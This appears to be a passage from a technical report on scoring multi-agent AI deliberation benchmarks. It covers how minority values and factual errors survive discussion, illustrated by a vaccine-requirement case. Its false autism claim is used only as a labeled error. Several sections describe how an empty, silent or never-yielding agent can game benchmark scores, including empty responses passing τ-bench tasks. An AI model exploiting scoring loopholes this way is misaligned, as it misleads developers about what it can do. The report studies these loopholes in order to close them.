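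Something similar could happen on a measles item about a vaccination requirement that lets any parent opt out by signing a form. One agent puts community protection first and expects few parents to sign, so it supports the requirement as a way to raise vaccination rates. Another puts parental choice first and expects every reluctant parent to sign, so it supports the requirement as a harmless reminder. They disagree about both the facts and the values, but a survival score would show no minority. Evidence about how many parents sign such forms could end their agreement.

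*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives a reason for treating the two disagreements differently. Trade based on different tastes is generally acceptable because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. But checking the facts won't expose every case of spurious unanimity. In one of Mongin's examples, everyone in a poor country agrees that a bridge to a richer neighbor would end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the traditions gone and sees the comfort of the poor as a drawback, because the poor might then demand more political power. The other wants the poor to be more comfortable and regrets losing the traditions. Both groups support the bridge, and no factual correction would reveal that they disagree about values.

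Agreement on a factual claim does not make it true. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, see only their own and put it back. Both draw white. Each concludes that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd, because the other person probably drew black. They agree, but anyone who knew about both draws would know that the number is two. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the restricted Pareto principle, which can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. A scorer therefore needs the answer key even for factual claims that every agent accepts.

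### Recording minorities claim by claim

A benchmark can find these hidden disagreements if the scorer asks every agent about each claim in the item's claim table before the discussion, and records who is in the minority on each. For the first measles group, the record would look like this:

| What the scorer counts | Minority before agent 2's correction | Minority after it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Agent 1 | Agent 3 |
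| The vaccine is safe | Agent 2, mistaken | None |
| Protection outweighs parental choice | Agent 3, on values | Agent 3, on values |

The last row stays the same because agent 3's values stay the same. The scorer should look for value minorities like this one among agents on both the winning and losing sides of a vote, and in unanimous groups. It should also flag any item on which the majority verdict differs from the verdict implied by the majority's claims, because correcting a single error there may reverse the outcome.

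The same record helps check the group's joint output. The statement "most agents oppose the requirement" includes agent 3's verdict but leaves out its reason, so a reader might assume that the majority considers the vaccine dangerous, which only agent 2 believes.

### What a record of claims can miss

Agreement for different reasons isn't always suspect. Mongin's definition of spurious unanimity covers the legislators who want to protect the habitat, but his argument that the reasons oppose each other fits the bridge example much better. Protecting the habitat can satisfy the scientific, religious and economic aims together, and a group that finds such a policy has accomplished something. A benchmark should record the three reasons without treating the agreement as a failure.

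The number of minorities also depends on how many claims the designer lists. If an agent has a 20% chance of being in the minority on any one claim, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of being in the minority on at least one of ten. A designer could put almost every agent in the minority on some claim by splitting the item finely enough. It helps to count only the claims on which some agent's verdict depends, but the marks recording that dependence are uncertain.

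Agents may also reason from the verdict back to the claims. List and Pettit point out that nothing marks a proposition as a premise, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. An agent might be certain that schools shouldn't exclude unvaccinated children, and infer from this that protection doesn't outweigh parental choice. The verdict is then its more basic commitment, and a scorer that treats it only as a consequence of the claims misrepresents the agent's position.

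Finally, agents can accept all the same claims but disagree about what follows from them. Suppose a fourth agent believes that the vaccine is safe and that protection outweighs parental choice, but opposes a requirement until the state has tried free clinics and reminders. It rejects the rule that the other three used to reach their verdicts. List includes this link between reasons and verdict among the propositions that a group may have to decide. A designer can likewise add the claim "If the vaccine is safe and protection outweighs parental choice, schools should require vaccination", and usually label it evaluative. But designers won't anticipate every such dispute, so the scorer still needs each agent's verdict, which is the only place this agent's dissent would appear if the group agreed on every listed claim.

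## Scoring items that mix facts and values

By the end of a discussion of a mixed item, the scorer has a record of which claims each agent held before and after, which of those claims are refuted, and what each agent would probably decide without its errors. The scorer still has to turn this record into a score.

A limited search of research preprints found no published rule for how a deliberation benchmark should score items that mix facts and values, though one may exist elsewhere. The formulas below are illustrations for a designer to adapt.

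The closest precedent is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI answers to political questions. Its procedure for judging neutrality first sorts questions into types, including factual, loaded and normative. An answer to a loaded question should correct the false premise without overcorrecting, and an answer to a normative question should balance the competing positions. The question "Why do schools force a vaccine that causes autism on families who object?" seems to call for both, but Wilde and colleagues keep the full decision procedure private, so outsiders can't see how it would handle this case. The procedure also judges single answers rather than changes over a discussion.

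NewsBench reports neutrality, factual accuracy and source quality separately, which reveals a difference between models that a single combined score would have hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average source quality of four models, at 81.5 out of 100, but only 58.9% of its responses contained no false claim. GPT-5.5 scored lower on source quality (74.3), but 91.1% of its responses contained no false claim.

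The factual part of a mixed item may be no easier to score than the value part. Wilde and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well on whether a response was neutral (α = 0.72) but much less on whether a claim was true (α = 0.39). Most of the factual disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, for example how many countries count as "most states".

### Three rates and a verdict score

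It is simplest to count each claim once for every agent that holds it. The measles dissenter that believes the autism claim and also puts parental choice first therefore contributes one factual error and one minority value. A scorer can then calculate three rates:

$$V = \frac{\text{minority evaluative claims still represented afterward}}{\text{minority evaluative claims held before}}$$

$$E = \frac{\text{refuted claims given up}}{\text{refuted claims held before}}$$

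$$T = \frac{\text{correct minority claims kept}}{\text{correct minority claims held before}}$$

The three rates are value retention ($V$), error correction ($E$) and truth retention ($T$). An agent that denies an established claim, for example that measles spreads easily among unvaccinated schoolchildren, also holds a refuted claim. If no agent held the kind of claim a rate measures, the scorer should leave that rate blank, because a zero would look like a failure.

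Error correction includes errors held by the majority, so unlike the whole-item survival score, it rises when a correct minority persuades the majority. In the earlier example, eight agents believe the autism claim and two know it is false. If the two keep their belief but persuade nobody, truth retention is 1 and error correction is 0. If they persuade all eight, both rates are 1.

A scorer also needs a test for whether an agent has given up a claim. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) pairs loaded political questions, which take a false claim for granted, with direct questions about the same claim. The direct questions come in two versions, one correctly answered "yes" and the other "no", so a model can't do well by always agreeing. The loaded question tests whether the model rejects the false claim when someone else assumes it. A deliberation benchmark could do the same. An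 agent that denies the autism claim when asked directly, but lets it pass when a peer writes about "all the children this vaccine has harmed", has only partly given it up.

The three rates don't show whether an agent ended up with a verdict that fits its values. For that, a scorer can compare the agent's final verdict $v_i$ with $\hat{v}_i$, the verdict that the correction test predicts. The verdict score is the share of agents for which the two match:

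$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i=\hat{v}_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of minority agents for which the test gives a clear prediction. If an agent's corrected copies choose "require it" in 11 of 20 runs and "do not require it" in the other nine, the test gives no clear prediction for that agent. The scorer should leave such agents out and report how many there were. A designer can calculate the same score for the majority, whose verdicts may also rest on errors.

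The calculations below assume that the correction test predicts "require it" for the autism dissenter and "do not require it" for the other two measles dissenters.

### Five rules applied to the measles dissenters

A designer could use these quantities, or ignore them, in at least five ways:

1. Exclude mixed items from the benchmark.
2. Score the whole item, giving 1 if the minority verdict survives and 0 if it doesn't.
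3. Give credit for a surviving value only if its holder no longer holds any refuted claim (gated credit).
4. Report the rates separately.
5. Combine the rates with weights.

For the fifth rule, let $w$ be the weight on value retention, so that the score is

$$W = wV + (1-w)E.$$

The table uses equal weights ($w = 0.5$). If an agent has only a value or only an error to score, its weighted score is the one rate that applies. The table also assumes that an agent with a minority value abandons it when it changes its verdict. Truth retention is blank throughout because none of the three dissenters holds a correct minority claim. The first rule scores no outcomes, so it has no column.

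| Dissenter | Verdict | Error | Whole item | Gated credit | Value retention | Error correction | Weighted | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism only | Kept | Kept | 1 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autism only | Kept | Dropped | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Autism only | Dropped | Kept | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Autism only | Dropped | Dropped | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parental choice only | Kept | None held | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
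| Parental choice only | Dropped | None held | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Both views | Kept | Kept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both views | Kept | Dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both views | Dropped | Kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both views | Dropped | Dropped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rules score the parental-choice dissenter, which has no factual error, the same way. For the autism dissenter, the whole-item and weighted rules give opposite scores in the two most natural outcomes. If the agent keeps both its factual error and its verdict, the whole-item score is 1 and the weighted score is 0. If it accepts the evidence and changes its verdict, the whole-item score is 0 and the weighted score is 1.

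The verdict score can also mislead. If an agent dissents because it believes the vaccine causes autism, then gives in to the majority while still believing this, it gets a verdict score of 1 because it reached the predicted verdict. The error correction score shows that the belief didn't change. But that score doesn't reveal the reverse case, in which the agent drops the error but keeps its verdict, perhaps on a ground it has only just thought of. A scorer needs both numbers to spot these cases.

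The same rules can score a whole discussion, such as the three from the beginning of the report, in which ten agents start out split seven to three. Gated credit here is the average for the two agents with a minority value, and the weighted score combines the rates for the whole group.

| What happens | Whole item | Gated credit | Value retention | Error correction | Weighted | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
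| Nobody moves | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Evidence corrects the autism belief | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The parental-choice dissenter gives in | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Only the whole-item score ranks the discussion in which nobody changes position highest. Gated credit, the weighted score and the verdict score all rank the discussion with the correction first and the one with the surrender last. On this item, dropping the whole-item score matters more than which of the other three replaces it. Those three differ mainly in how they score agents that hold both an error and a minority value.

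### Leaving mixed items out

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to the first rule in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 controversial issues, and chose questions about values, such as whether to favor carbon taxes, over questions of fact, such as whether climate change is occurring. This let them define a neutral response by how well people on each side liked it, without deciding who was right.

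Someone who doubts that climate change is occurring has little reason to want a carbon tax, so a question about the tax mixes fact and value. Stray and colleagues accept that facts and values are deeply entangled in most controversies. It is easy to leave out purely factual questions, but leaving out every question that depends on a fact would remove most political questions. The No-Consensus Benchmark of Radharapu and colleagues keeps mixed items but treats both answers as valid, so it in effect scores each item as a whole.

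Excluding mixed items has a limited use. If a designer can find a few items on which agents agree about all the relevant facts, value retention on those items can be compared with retention on the mixed ones. A system that preserves minority values when the facts are agreed but loses them on mixed items may be discarding values along with factual errors.

### Withholding credit until the error is gone

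Gated credit appeals to people who worry that a benchmark will protect misinformation. It has a precedent in *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how language models report the positions of political parties. A report counts as faithful only if it captures the party's stance and passes every other check, such as not inventing policies.

An all-or-nothing standard makes sense for a report, since a reader can't tell which part is invented. It works badly for the dissenter that believes the autism claim and also puts parental choice first. As long as this agent holds the error, its gated credit is 0, whether the group preserves its commitment to parental choice or persuades the agent to drop it. A developer tuning a system to raise the score would have no reason to protect that commitment unless the system could also correct the error.

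Gating would also be unfair to the people whose views the agent represents. A parent can be wrong about autism and still have a legitimate view about who should make medical decisions. People who know less about a subject are likely to hold more false beliefs about it, so gating would count their values less often than those of well-informed people. The score formally applies to the AI system, but if developers use it to decide whose values a summary should include, the parent's values could be left out.

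Gating also penalizes agents for making more claims. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, an agent has a 14% chance of making at least one error in five claims and a 40% chance in 17. The NewsBench results show a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher average share of false claims than Grok 4.3 (4.30% against 3.62%), but slightly fewer of its responses contained at least one (41.1% against 42.9%). Grok's responses averaged 19 claims, and Claude's averaged 17.

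The best argument for gating is that some values depend on the error. An agent might say that parents have a right to refuse dangerous treatments, then lose interest in that right on learning that the vaccine isn't dangerous. The correction test can identify such cases because it collects each agent's ratings of evaluative claims as well as its verdict. If corrected copies of the agent drop the evaluative claim when they accept the facts, the scorer can leave it out of value retention. If they still hold it, as with parental choice for the dissenter with both views, the claim deserves credit even while the agent is still wrong about autism.

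### Choosing the weights

A weighted score avoids the gate but requires deciding how much keeping a value counts relative to correcting an error. With equal weights, the dissenter with both views scores 0.5 whether it keeps both its value and its error or drops both. Most people would consider one of these outcomes better, though they might disagree about which.

Other evaluations commonly use weighted scoring. *PRBench* (2025), which grades answers to professional questions, gives each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For a measles agent, a designer could give +1 for keeping the value and −1 for keeping the error. The dissenter with both views would then score 1 for keeping only the value, 0 for keeping both or neither, and −1 for keeping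 only the error.

These scores match those in the table once they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so penalizing an error instead of rewarding its correction doesn't change the ranking here. The choice can matter when a designer averages over items with different numbers of errors, and PRBench normalizes its category scores partly to reduce this effect. The PRBench formula also requires at least one positive criterion per question, so it couldn't score the autism dissenter on the error alone.

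No evidence can establish the right weight, because the question of how bad it is to lose a value compared with keeping an error is itself evaluative. The designer can, however, report how much the weight matters. Suppose system A retains 90% of minority values and corrects 40% of errors, while system B retains 60% and corrects 80%. System A has the higher weighted score only if

$$0.9w + 0.4(1-w) > 0.6w + 0.8(1-w),$$

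which means that $w$ must be greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. Someone who cares slightly more about values than errors, with a weight of 0.55, would still choose B. Publishing this threshold tells readers more than a single ranking does. Net Gain, from *Minority Sentinel*, doesn't face this choice between values and errors because it counts only correct and incorrect answers.

Reporting the rates separately is the best default because nobody has to agree on a weight, and readers who want a single number can calculate their own. But separate rates often don't produce a winner, as with systems A and B, and a developer can advertise whichever rate looks best. A benchmark should therefore publish value retention, error correction, truth retention and the verdict score together, with the number of cases behind each and the same rates from a no-peer control. A designer can also run artificial test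 agents to check whether any of the scores rewards an agent that never changes its mind.

### When a value minority is persuaded

Discussing values would be pointless if nobody could be persuaded, but value retention falls whenever an agent gives up a minority value, even if someone gave it an excellent reason. The verdict score also falls if the agent changes its verdict, because the correction test predicts how the agent would respond to facts, not to moral arguments.

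In a related argument about neutral AI, Stray and colleagues say that a system that never influenced anyone's politics would have to hide the facts most likely to change a person's mind. They also think that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade people. Hewitt and colleagues defend Deliberative Polls on similar grounds, arguing that participants change their minds mainly by recognizing reasons they endorse. On either view, it isn't a loss when someone gives up a value for a good reason.

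*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of opinion change in deliberation, describes the political scientist Michael Neblo's 2007 argument that the case for deliberation depends on whether people change their minds in the right way, for example in response to reasons. It is hard to tell whether they have. In five small groups, Neblo found that influence followed networks of respect rather than friendship or familiarity. That is encouraging, but a person may also defer to someone they respect without considering the argument.

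AI agents allow a more direct test. When an agent changes its mind and cites an argument, the scorer can show that argument privately to several copies of the agent from before the discussion, without revealing how many peers agreed with it. If these copies change their minds much more often than copies asked again without the argument, the argument was probably enough to change the agent's mind. If they don't, the agent probably responded to something else, such as the size of the majority. The scorer should also check the argument's factual claims, because language models often adopt wrong answers when a peer defends them plausibly.

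Passing this test shows that the argument changed the agent's view, but not that it was a good argument. People on both sides would have to judge that, and they may disagree. A scorer can make this judgment visible by reporting value retention both with and without the losses that pass the test. Suppose agents hold ten minority values and six remain after the discussion. Strict value retention, which counts every loss, is 0.60. If three of the four lost values pass the test, leaving them out gives 6/7, or 0.86. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and a large gap means that the result depends on what readers count as persuasion.

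### What to do with open claims

An open claim doesn't belong in error correction or truth retention, because nobody knows whether its holder is right. Wilde and colleagues label a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicts it, and label all others true, including ambiguous ones. That default is sensible for a score that counts only false claims, but in truth retention it would count unproven beliefs as correct.

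*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) gives partial credit instead. When one agent criticizes another's argument, an adjudicator decides who prevailed. If the critique is valid, the critic gains 1 point and the defender loses 1. If the defender gives a valid rebuttal, the defender gains 1 point and the critic loses 0.5. If the exchange remains unresolved, the critic gets 0 and the defender gains 0.25. That 0.25 would be a problem in a survival score, because an agent could collect it repeatedly by holding as many unsettled claims as possible.

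It is better to keep open claims out of the three rates and record separately whether the group's report still mentions them. In 1984, a group discussing ulcers should have been able to recommend the standard treatment, but its report should also have said that two doctors suspected bacteria. If later evidence settles an open claim, the scorer can use the saved record to recalculate the rates with the new answer key.

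An open claim can also make an agent's verdict impossible to score. If copies of the agent reach different verdicts depending on whether they assume the claim is true or false, there is no verdict the agent ought to have reached, so the scorer should leave the item out of the verdict score.

### An agent's answer and the group's summary

A minority view can survive in its holder's final answer but not in the group's report, or the reverse. The parental-choice dissenter may keep its position while the report records only that the group favors the requirement. It may also change its mind while the report still records that one agent objected on behalf of parents. A scorer should therefore calculate value retention and truth retention separately for the agents' answers and for the report.

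*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a case in which a correct minority view survived in the discussion record but not in the final answer. A radiology agent examining a medical image reported enlarged ventricles, while a cardiology agent and an internal medicine agent called them normal. The agent that combined their answers noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but it still chose the majority's answer, which was wrong. Anyone who checked only the agents' messages would conclude that the correct view had survived.

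*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides the most detailed evidence about summaries. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, with 300 people for each of ten questions. Language models summarized these opinions, and another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary, including how well it reflected their perspective. A small model, DeliberationJudge, was trained on these ratings to predict how well a summary would represent a given opinion. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model tested. DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models.

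Summaries represented minority opinions less well than others, whichever way the researchers defined a minority. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI had changed people's lives. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who thought they held a minority view scored up to 0.08 lower on the tariff question and about 0.02 lower on the AI question. When the researchers detected unusual opinions automatically, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Across all ten questions, automatically detected minorities scored 0.036 lower than everyone else, while randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower.

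A gap of 0.036 is small, but it is half the difference between the best and worst overall scores among the 18 models (0.072). DeliberationJudge may account for part of the gap, because its agreement with people is moderate and a model trained mostly on common opinions may be worse at recognizing an unusual one in a summary.

The self-identified and automatically identified minorities had few members in common. On tariffs, fewer than a tenth of the people in either group belonged to both. One person who identified as a minority wrote that they weren't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data, as many others had. The automatic method first grouped people by their stance on tariffs and then looked for unusual opinions within each group. It picked out someone who liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. This person may have held the majority stance for a rare reason,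 in which case a survival score based on verdicts would not have counted them as a minority.

DeliberationBank measures whether a summary reflects an opinion, not whether the opinion is true. One of its questions asks whether the government should be able to enforce vaccination and quarantine during severe epidemics. Someone who opposes this because they believe vaccines cause autism might give the highest rating to a summary that repeats the claim as fact. A deliberation benchmark can use this kind of representation score to measure how well the group's report retains its members' values, if the scorer applies it to evaluative claims rather than whole opinions.

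### Describing a mistaken view without endorsing it

A group's report may need to mention the autism claim to explain why some agents voted as they did. This is an error if the report presents the claim as true, but not if it only says that those agents believed it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how badly a scorer can go wrong by ignoring this difference.

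Rodrigues studied teams of three agents that planned a trip, in which the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A language model judged how often each agent's output contradicted the correct facts. This rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when agents could read one another's full output. But many of the outputs mentioned the wrong destination only to point out the booking agent's mistake, so the increase does not by itself show that the error spread.

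Three judges from different companies then relabeled the outputs, marking each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly, or absent. If $H_A$ is the rate of wrong assertions and $H_T$ the rate of wrong values that agents only attribute to someone else, a judge that counts every mention measures

$$H_M = H_A + H_T.$$

By this measure, letting agents read one another's output raised the rate by 0.20. The rate of wrong assertions alone changed by −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs from teammates that had been exposed to the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another source and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that sharing output contaminates the team. Humans have not yet validated the relabeling, and it covers only one experimental setup. Wrong assertions also rose slightly in some later runs, so errors may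 still spread somewhat.

A scorer can use the same four labels for a group's report. A refuted claim counts as an error if the report asserts it, but not if the report attributes it to the agents who believed it. An evaluative claim counts as represented if the report attributes it to the agents who held it. For example, the report can state that some agents thought parents should decide without endorsing that view.

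Attribution alone doesn't make a report accurate, however. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists false balance, presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid, as a form of political bias. The sentence "Some agents believe the vaccine causes autism, while others disagree" attributes the claim correctly but misleads the reader about the evidence. The report should say that the claim is false. Polistemics adds a check for reports that soften a position. A report that turns the autism claim into "health concerns" is easier to accept but conceals the reason for the vote.

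| What the report says | How to score it |
|---|---|
| "A requirement would expose children to a risk of autism." | Asserts a refuted claim |
| "Some agents believe the vaccine causes autism, while others disagree." | Attributes the claim but creates false balance |
| "Some agents had health concerns." | Hides the claim |
| "Two agents believed the vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link." | Describes the claim and corrects it |

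One can reasonably argue for leaving out the mistaken view altogether. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research in which including false statements swayed an audience toward them, even with a fact-check. In response to a similar worry, Stray and colleagues argue that an idea is more than a fringe position if enough people believe it to cause a recognizable controversy. They also found that some people object to any mention of the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a response with one paragraph for each position than for a response that argued only for theirs.

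Whether to mention the autism claim should depend on what the report is for. A report that explains how a group voted has to mention the claim if an agent's final verdict still depends on it, because readers would otherwise attribute that vote to a value. If the agents gave up the claim during the discussion, the report can usually omit it. A public health leaflet based on the same discussion doesn't need to explain anyone's vote, so it could leave out the claim even if some agents still believe it. In each case, the scorer should judge how the report handles the autism claim separately from how it handles parental choice, so that a report gains nothing by removing both.

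## Checking that the benchmark does not reward stubbornness

A designer can find out what a score rewards by applying it to simple programs that follow a fixed rule. If a program that ignores evidence scores as well as one that responds to it, developers who tune their systems on that score may make them stubborn.

### Artificial agents

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and the artificial agent holds the minority verdict on each. On 40 items it dissents because of a value, on 30 it is right about a disputed fact, and on 30 it is wrong about one. To keep the arithmetic simple, each verdict depends on one claim, and the scorer counts only the artificial agent's claims. Here are the scores of three such agents:

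| Artificial agent | Whole-item survival | Value retention | Truth retention | Error correction | Verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Always yields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Gives up only refuted claims | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whole-item survival ranks the stubborn agent above the one that responds to evidence, because it deducts 30 points from the responsive agent for correcting 30 errors. The separate rates reverse this ranking. The agents tie on value retention and truth retention, and the responsive agent scores higher on error correction. The verdict score also ranks them correctly, but it gives the stubborn agent 70%, which could look respectable to readers who don't know what produced it.

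*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a rule for such comparisons. A metric $f$ can serve as a headline result only if an agent that does nothing, $a_0$, scores below a reference agent:

$$f(a_0) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

The rule came from work on migrating database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, where an empty migration had outscored the real agent on every headline metric published until then. In a deliberation benchmark, the do-nothing agent is the one that never yields. Whole-item survival fails the rule. Value retention and truth retention also fail, because the agent that never yields scores perfectly on both, and the rule requires a real agent to beat it rather than tie. Error correction fails if the agent that always yields replaces $a_0$. A benchmark should therefore never use value retention, truth retention or error correction alone as its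 headline metric.

This kind of flaw is easy to overlook. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct action on those tasks was to change nothing. It beat an agent running on GPT-4o. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run also passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

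A silent agent could exploit a deliberation benchmark too. If the scorer assumes that an agent has given up an error once the claim disappears from its messages, an agent that writes nothing gets 100% for error correction. Asking every agent directly about each claim prevents this. An agent that flips a coin is also worth running, since it should score about 50% in every column of the table. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark of behavioral experiments, tested its scoring rules with a script that pressed random keys, then tightened, replaced or dropped four rules that the script had passed too easily.

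In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models instead of scripts. They prompted agents to be dogmatic, to dominate the debate or to agree without evidence, and checked whether each of their four measures responded to the fault it was meant to detect. Their engagement measure fell by 81% when agents were dogmatic, while their measure of how evenly agents shared influence fell by only 5%. But the engagement measure multiplies the size of each change of stance by the quality of the reasoning, so an agent that keeps its position for an excellent reason scores zero. A test in which every agent behaves badly cannot reveal this problem, so a designer also needs artificial agents that are right to keep their position.

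Real systems are seldom as extreme as these agents, so the designer should also test intermediate cases. *GAUGE* (2026) ran one model in 12 configurations whose relative quality was known beforehand. A deliberation benchmark could similarly use programs that give up 25%, 50% and 75% of their refuted claims, and check that the score rises with that percentage. The test should also include a language model prompted to be stubborn, since Wan and colleagues found that such a prompt preserved diverse stances but not more facts.

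### Subtracting changes that discussion did not cause

Unlike these programs, language models often change their answers just because someone asks again, as Hao and colleagues found with their no-peer control. A scorer should therefore calculate each rate after the discussion and again after a no-peer control. Suppose 40 agents each start with one minority value and go through both conditions:

| | Kept in the control | Dropped in the control | Total |
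|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after discussion | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Dropped after discussion | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

Value retention is 24/40 = 0.60 after the discussion and 34/40 = 0.85 in the control. Someone who saw only the first number might blame the discussion for a loss of 40 percentage points, but its estimated effect is

$$0.60 - 0.85 = -0.25.$$

The same subtraction works for the other rates. If agents give up 18 of 30 errors after the discussion and 6 of 30 in the control, the discussion raises the error correction rate by 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. An agent that changes its mind at random scores about zero on both differences.

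Subtracting the total number of changes would be less informative. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge twice whether computer programs were correct. In the second round, they changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts whether they saw their peers' answers and reasoning, the answers alone, random answers, or nothing from peers. But when they saw random answers, 89.5% of their changes were toward the majority they were shown, excluding ties. Peers mainly influenced the direction of the changes, so a scorer who subtracted only totals would have found almost no effect.

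Models can also stop disagreeing without seeing any peers' answers. In Shu's no-peer control, the share of programs on which all seven models agreed rose from 43.2% to 83.6%, about four-fifths of the increase under full debate. The control asked the models to take a second careful look, which may have encouraged them to change. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses the same revision prompt in the control and the debate, so the prompt's wording can't explain a difference between them. It also has a noise control, in which agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. In a deliberation benchmark, an agent could read messages about rent control before answering again about vaccines. If it gives up its position on parental choice as often as it does after the real discussion, the arguments about vaccines probably weren't the reason.

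Missing answers can also distort the comparison. Shu dropped a program whenever software couldn't extract a verdict from one of the models' responses, which removed 277 of the 600 programs in the first debate round. Of the dropped programs, 31.1% had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Most of the unreadable responses came from one model. Comparing all 600 programs before the debate with only the remaining programs afterward would have overstated the loss of disagreement by about 13 points. A scorer should compare only items with usable answers in every condition, and report how contested the missing items were.

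### Planted errors and matched items

Tests with artificial agents check the formulas, but they don't show whether the scorer can find an error in what a language model writes. To find out, a designer can plant a known error in an item and make a matched version without it.

Both versions of the measles item could use an agent instructed to put parental choice first. In the planted version, the agent also reads an article claiming that the vaccine causes autism, while in the matched version it reads an accurate article of similar length and tone. The scorer should find the autism claim in the planted version if the agent adopts it, and find no such claim in the matched version.

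Comparing the two versions also shows whether a group discards values along with errors. Suppose agents keep their commitment to parental choice in 80% of runs of the matched version but only 55% of runs of the planted one. The 25-point drop suggests that being wrong about autism made them less credible on a question that evidence about autism doesn't settle. Before drawing that conclusion, the designer should use the correction test to rule out that the agents gave up the value because they had learned the facts.

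Giving the false article to eight agents and the accurate one to two makes the minority correct. The disputed claim stays the same, so it is easier to compare how well agents keep a true belief with how well they correct a false one.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) shows why the matched version matters. It compared an AI agent's analyses of real datasets with its analyses of copies in which the researchers had removed the relationships between variables. Six of 11 datasets failed at least one check, and the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship that the researchers had removed. A scorer that flags errors everywhere would do very well on the planted items, and only the matched items would expose its weakness.

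### Guessing the answer from the wording

An agent may do well on planted items by recognizing the item type. Suppose every value claim contains "should", and an agent keeps those claims but gives up all others when outnumbered. On the 100 items above, it would keep all 40 values and drop all 30 errors, but also drop all 30 correct claims. Its value retention and error correction would both be 100%, as would a weighted score combining only those two rates. Its truth retention would be zero, so a combined score should include that rate too.

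Truth retention wouldn't catch a stubborn agent that also recognizes popular myths. The autism claim is so familiar that a model may reject it from memory, whatever its peers write. To test whether agents respond to evidence, a designer can invent a case with two versions and make the same claim true in one and false in the other. For example, someone could claim that new filters remove lead from an imaginary town's drinking water. Laboratory results would confirm the claim in one version and refute it in the other, so an agent couldn't judge it by its wording. Invented cases lack the history and loyalties of real disputes, so they should supplement the real items rather than replace them.

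The designer can check for clues to which side is right by giving a language model the claims without the evidence and asking it to choose. On balanced pairs, the model should be right about half the time. It is fine if the model can tell factual from evaluative claims, since agents need to know the difference.

Matching the style of the claims is not enough. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models distort facts to serve an institution's goals, includes facts that are similar in style but either favorable or adverse to the institution. Llama-3.1-70B still recovered 95.0% of these labels when it saw one fact along with the institution's objective and the recipient's situation. One would expect this from a model that understands the facts, but it means that similar phrasing can't hide a label that follows from the content.

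### What mislabeled claims do to the scores

Suppose annotators label 10% of the mistaken minorities as value minorities. In the 100-item benchmark, that moves three items, leaving 43 with the value label and 27 with the mistaken one. The agent that gives up only refuted claims will drop its position on those three, so its value retention falls to 40/43, or 93%. It loses seven points for correcting errors that the annotators missed, while the agent that never yields still gets 100%.

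More generally, if a share $m$ of the items with a value label are really mistaken minorities, measured value retention is

$$V' = (1-m)V + m(1-E),$$

assuming that agents correct the mislabeled errors as often as the others. Here $m$ is 3/43, or about 7%. If true value retention is 0.80, raising error correction from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers the measured figure from 0.77 to 0.75, although the agents keep exactly as many values as before.

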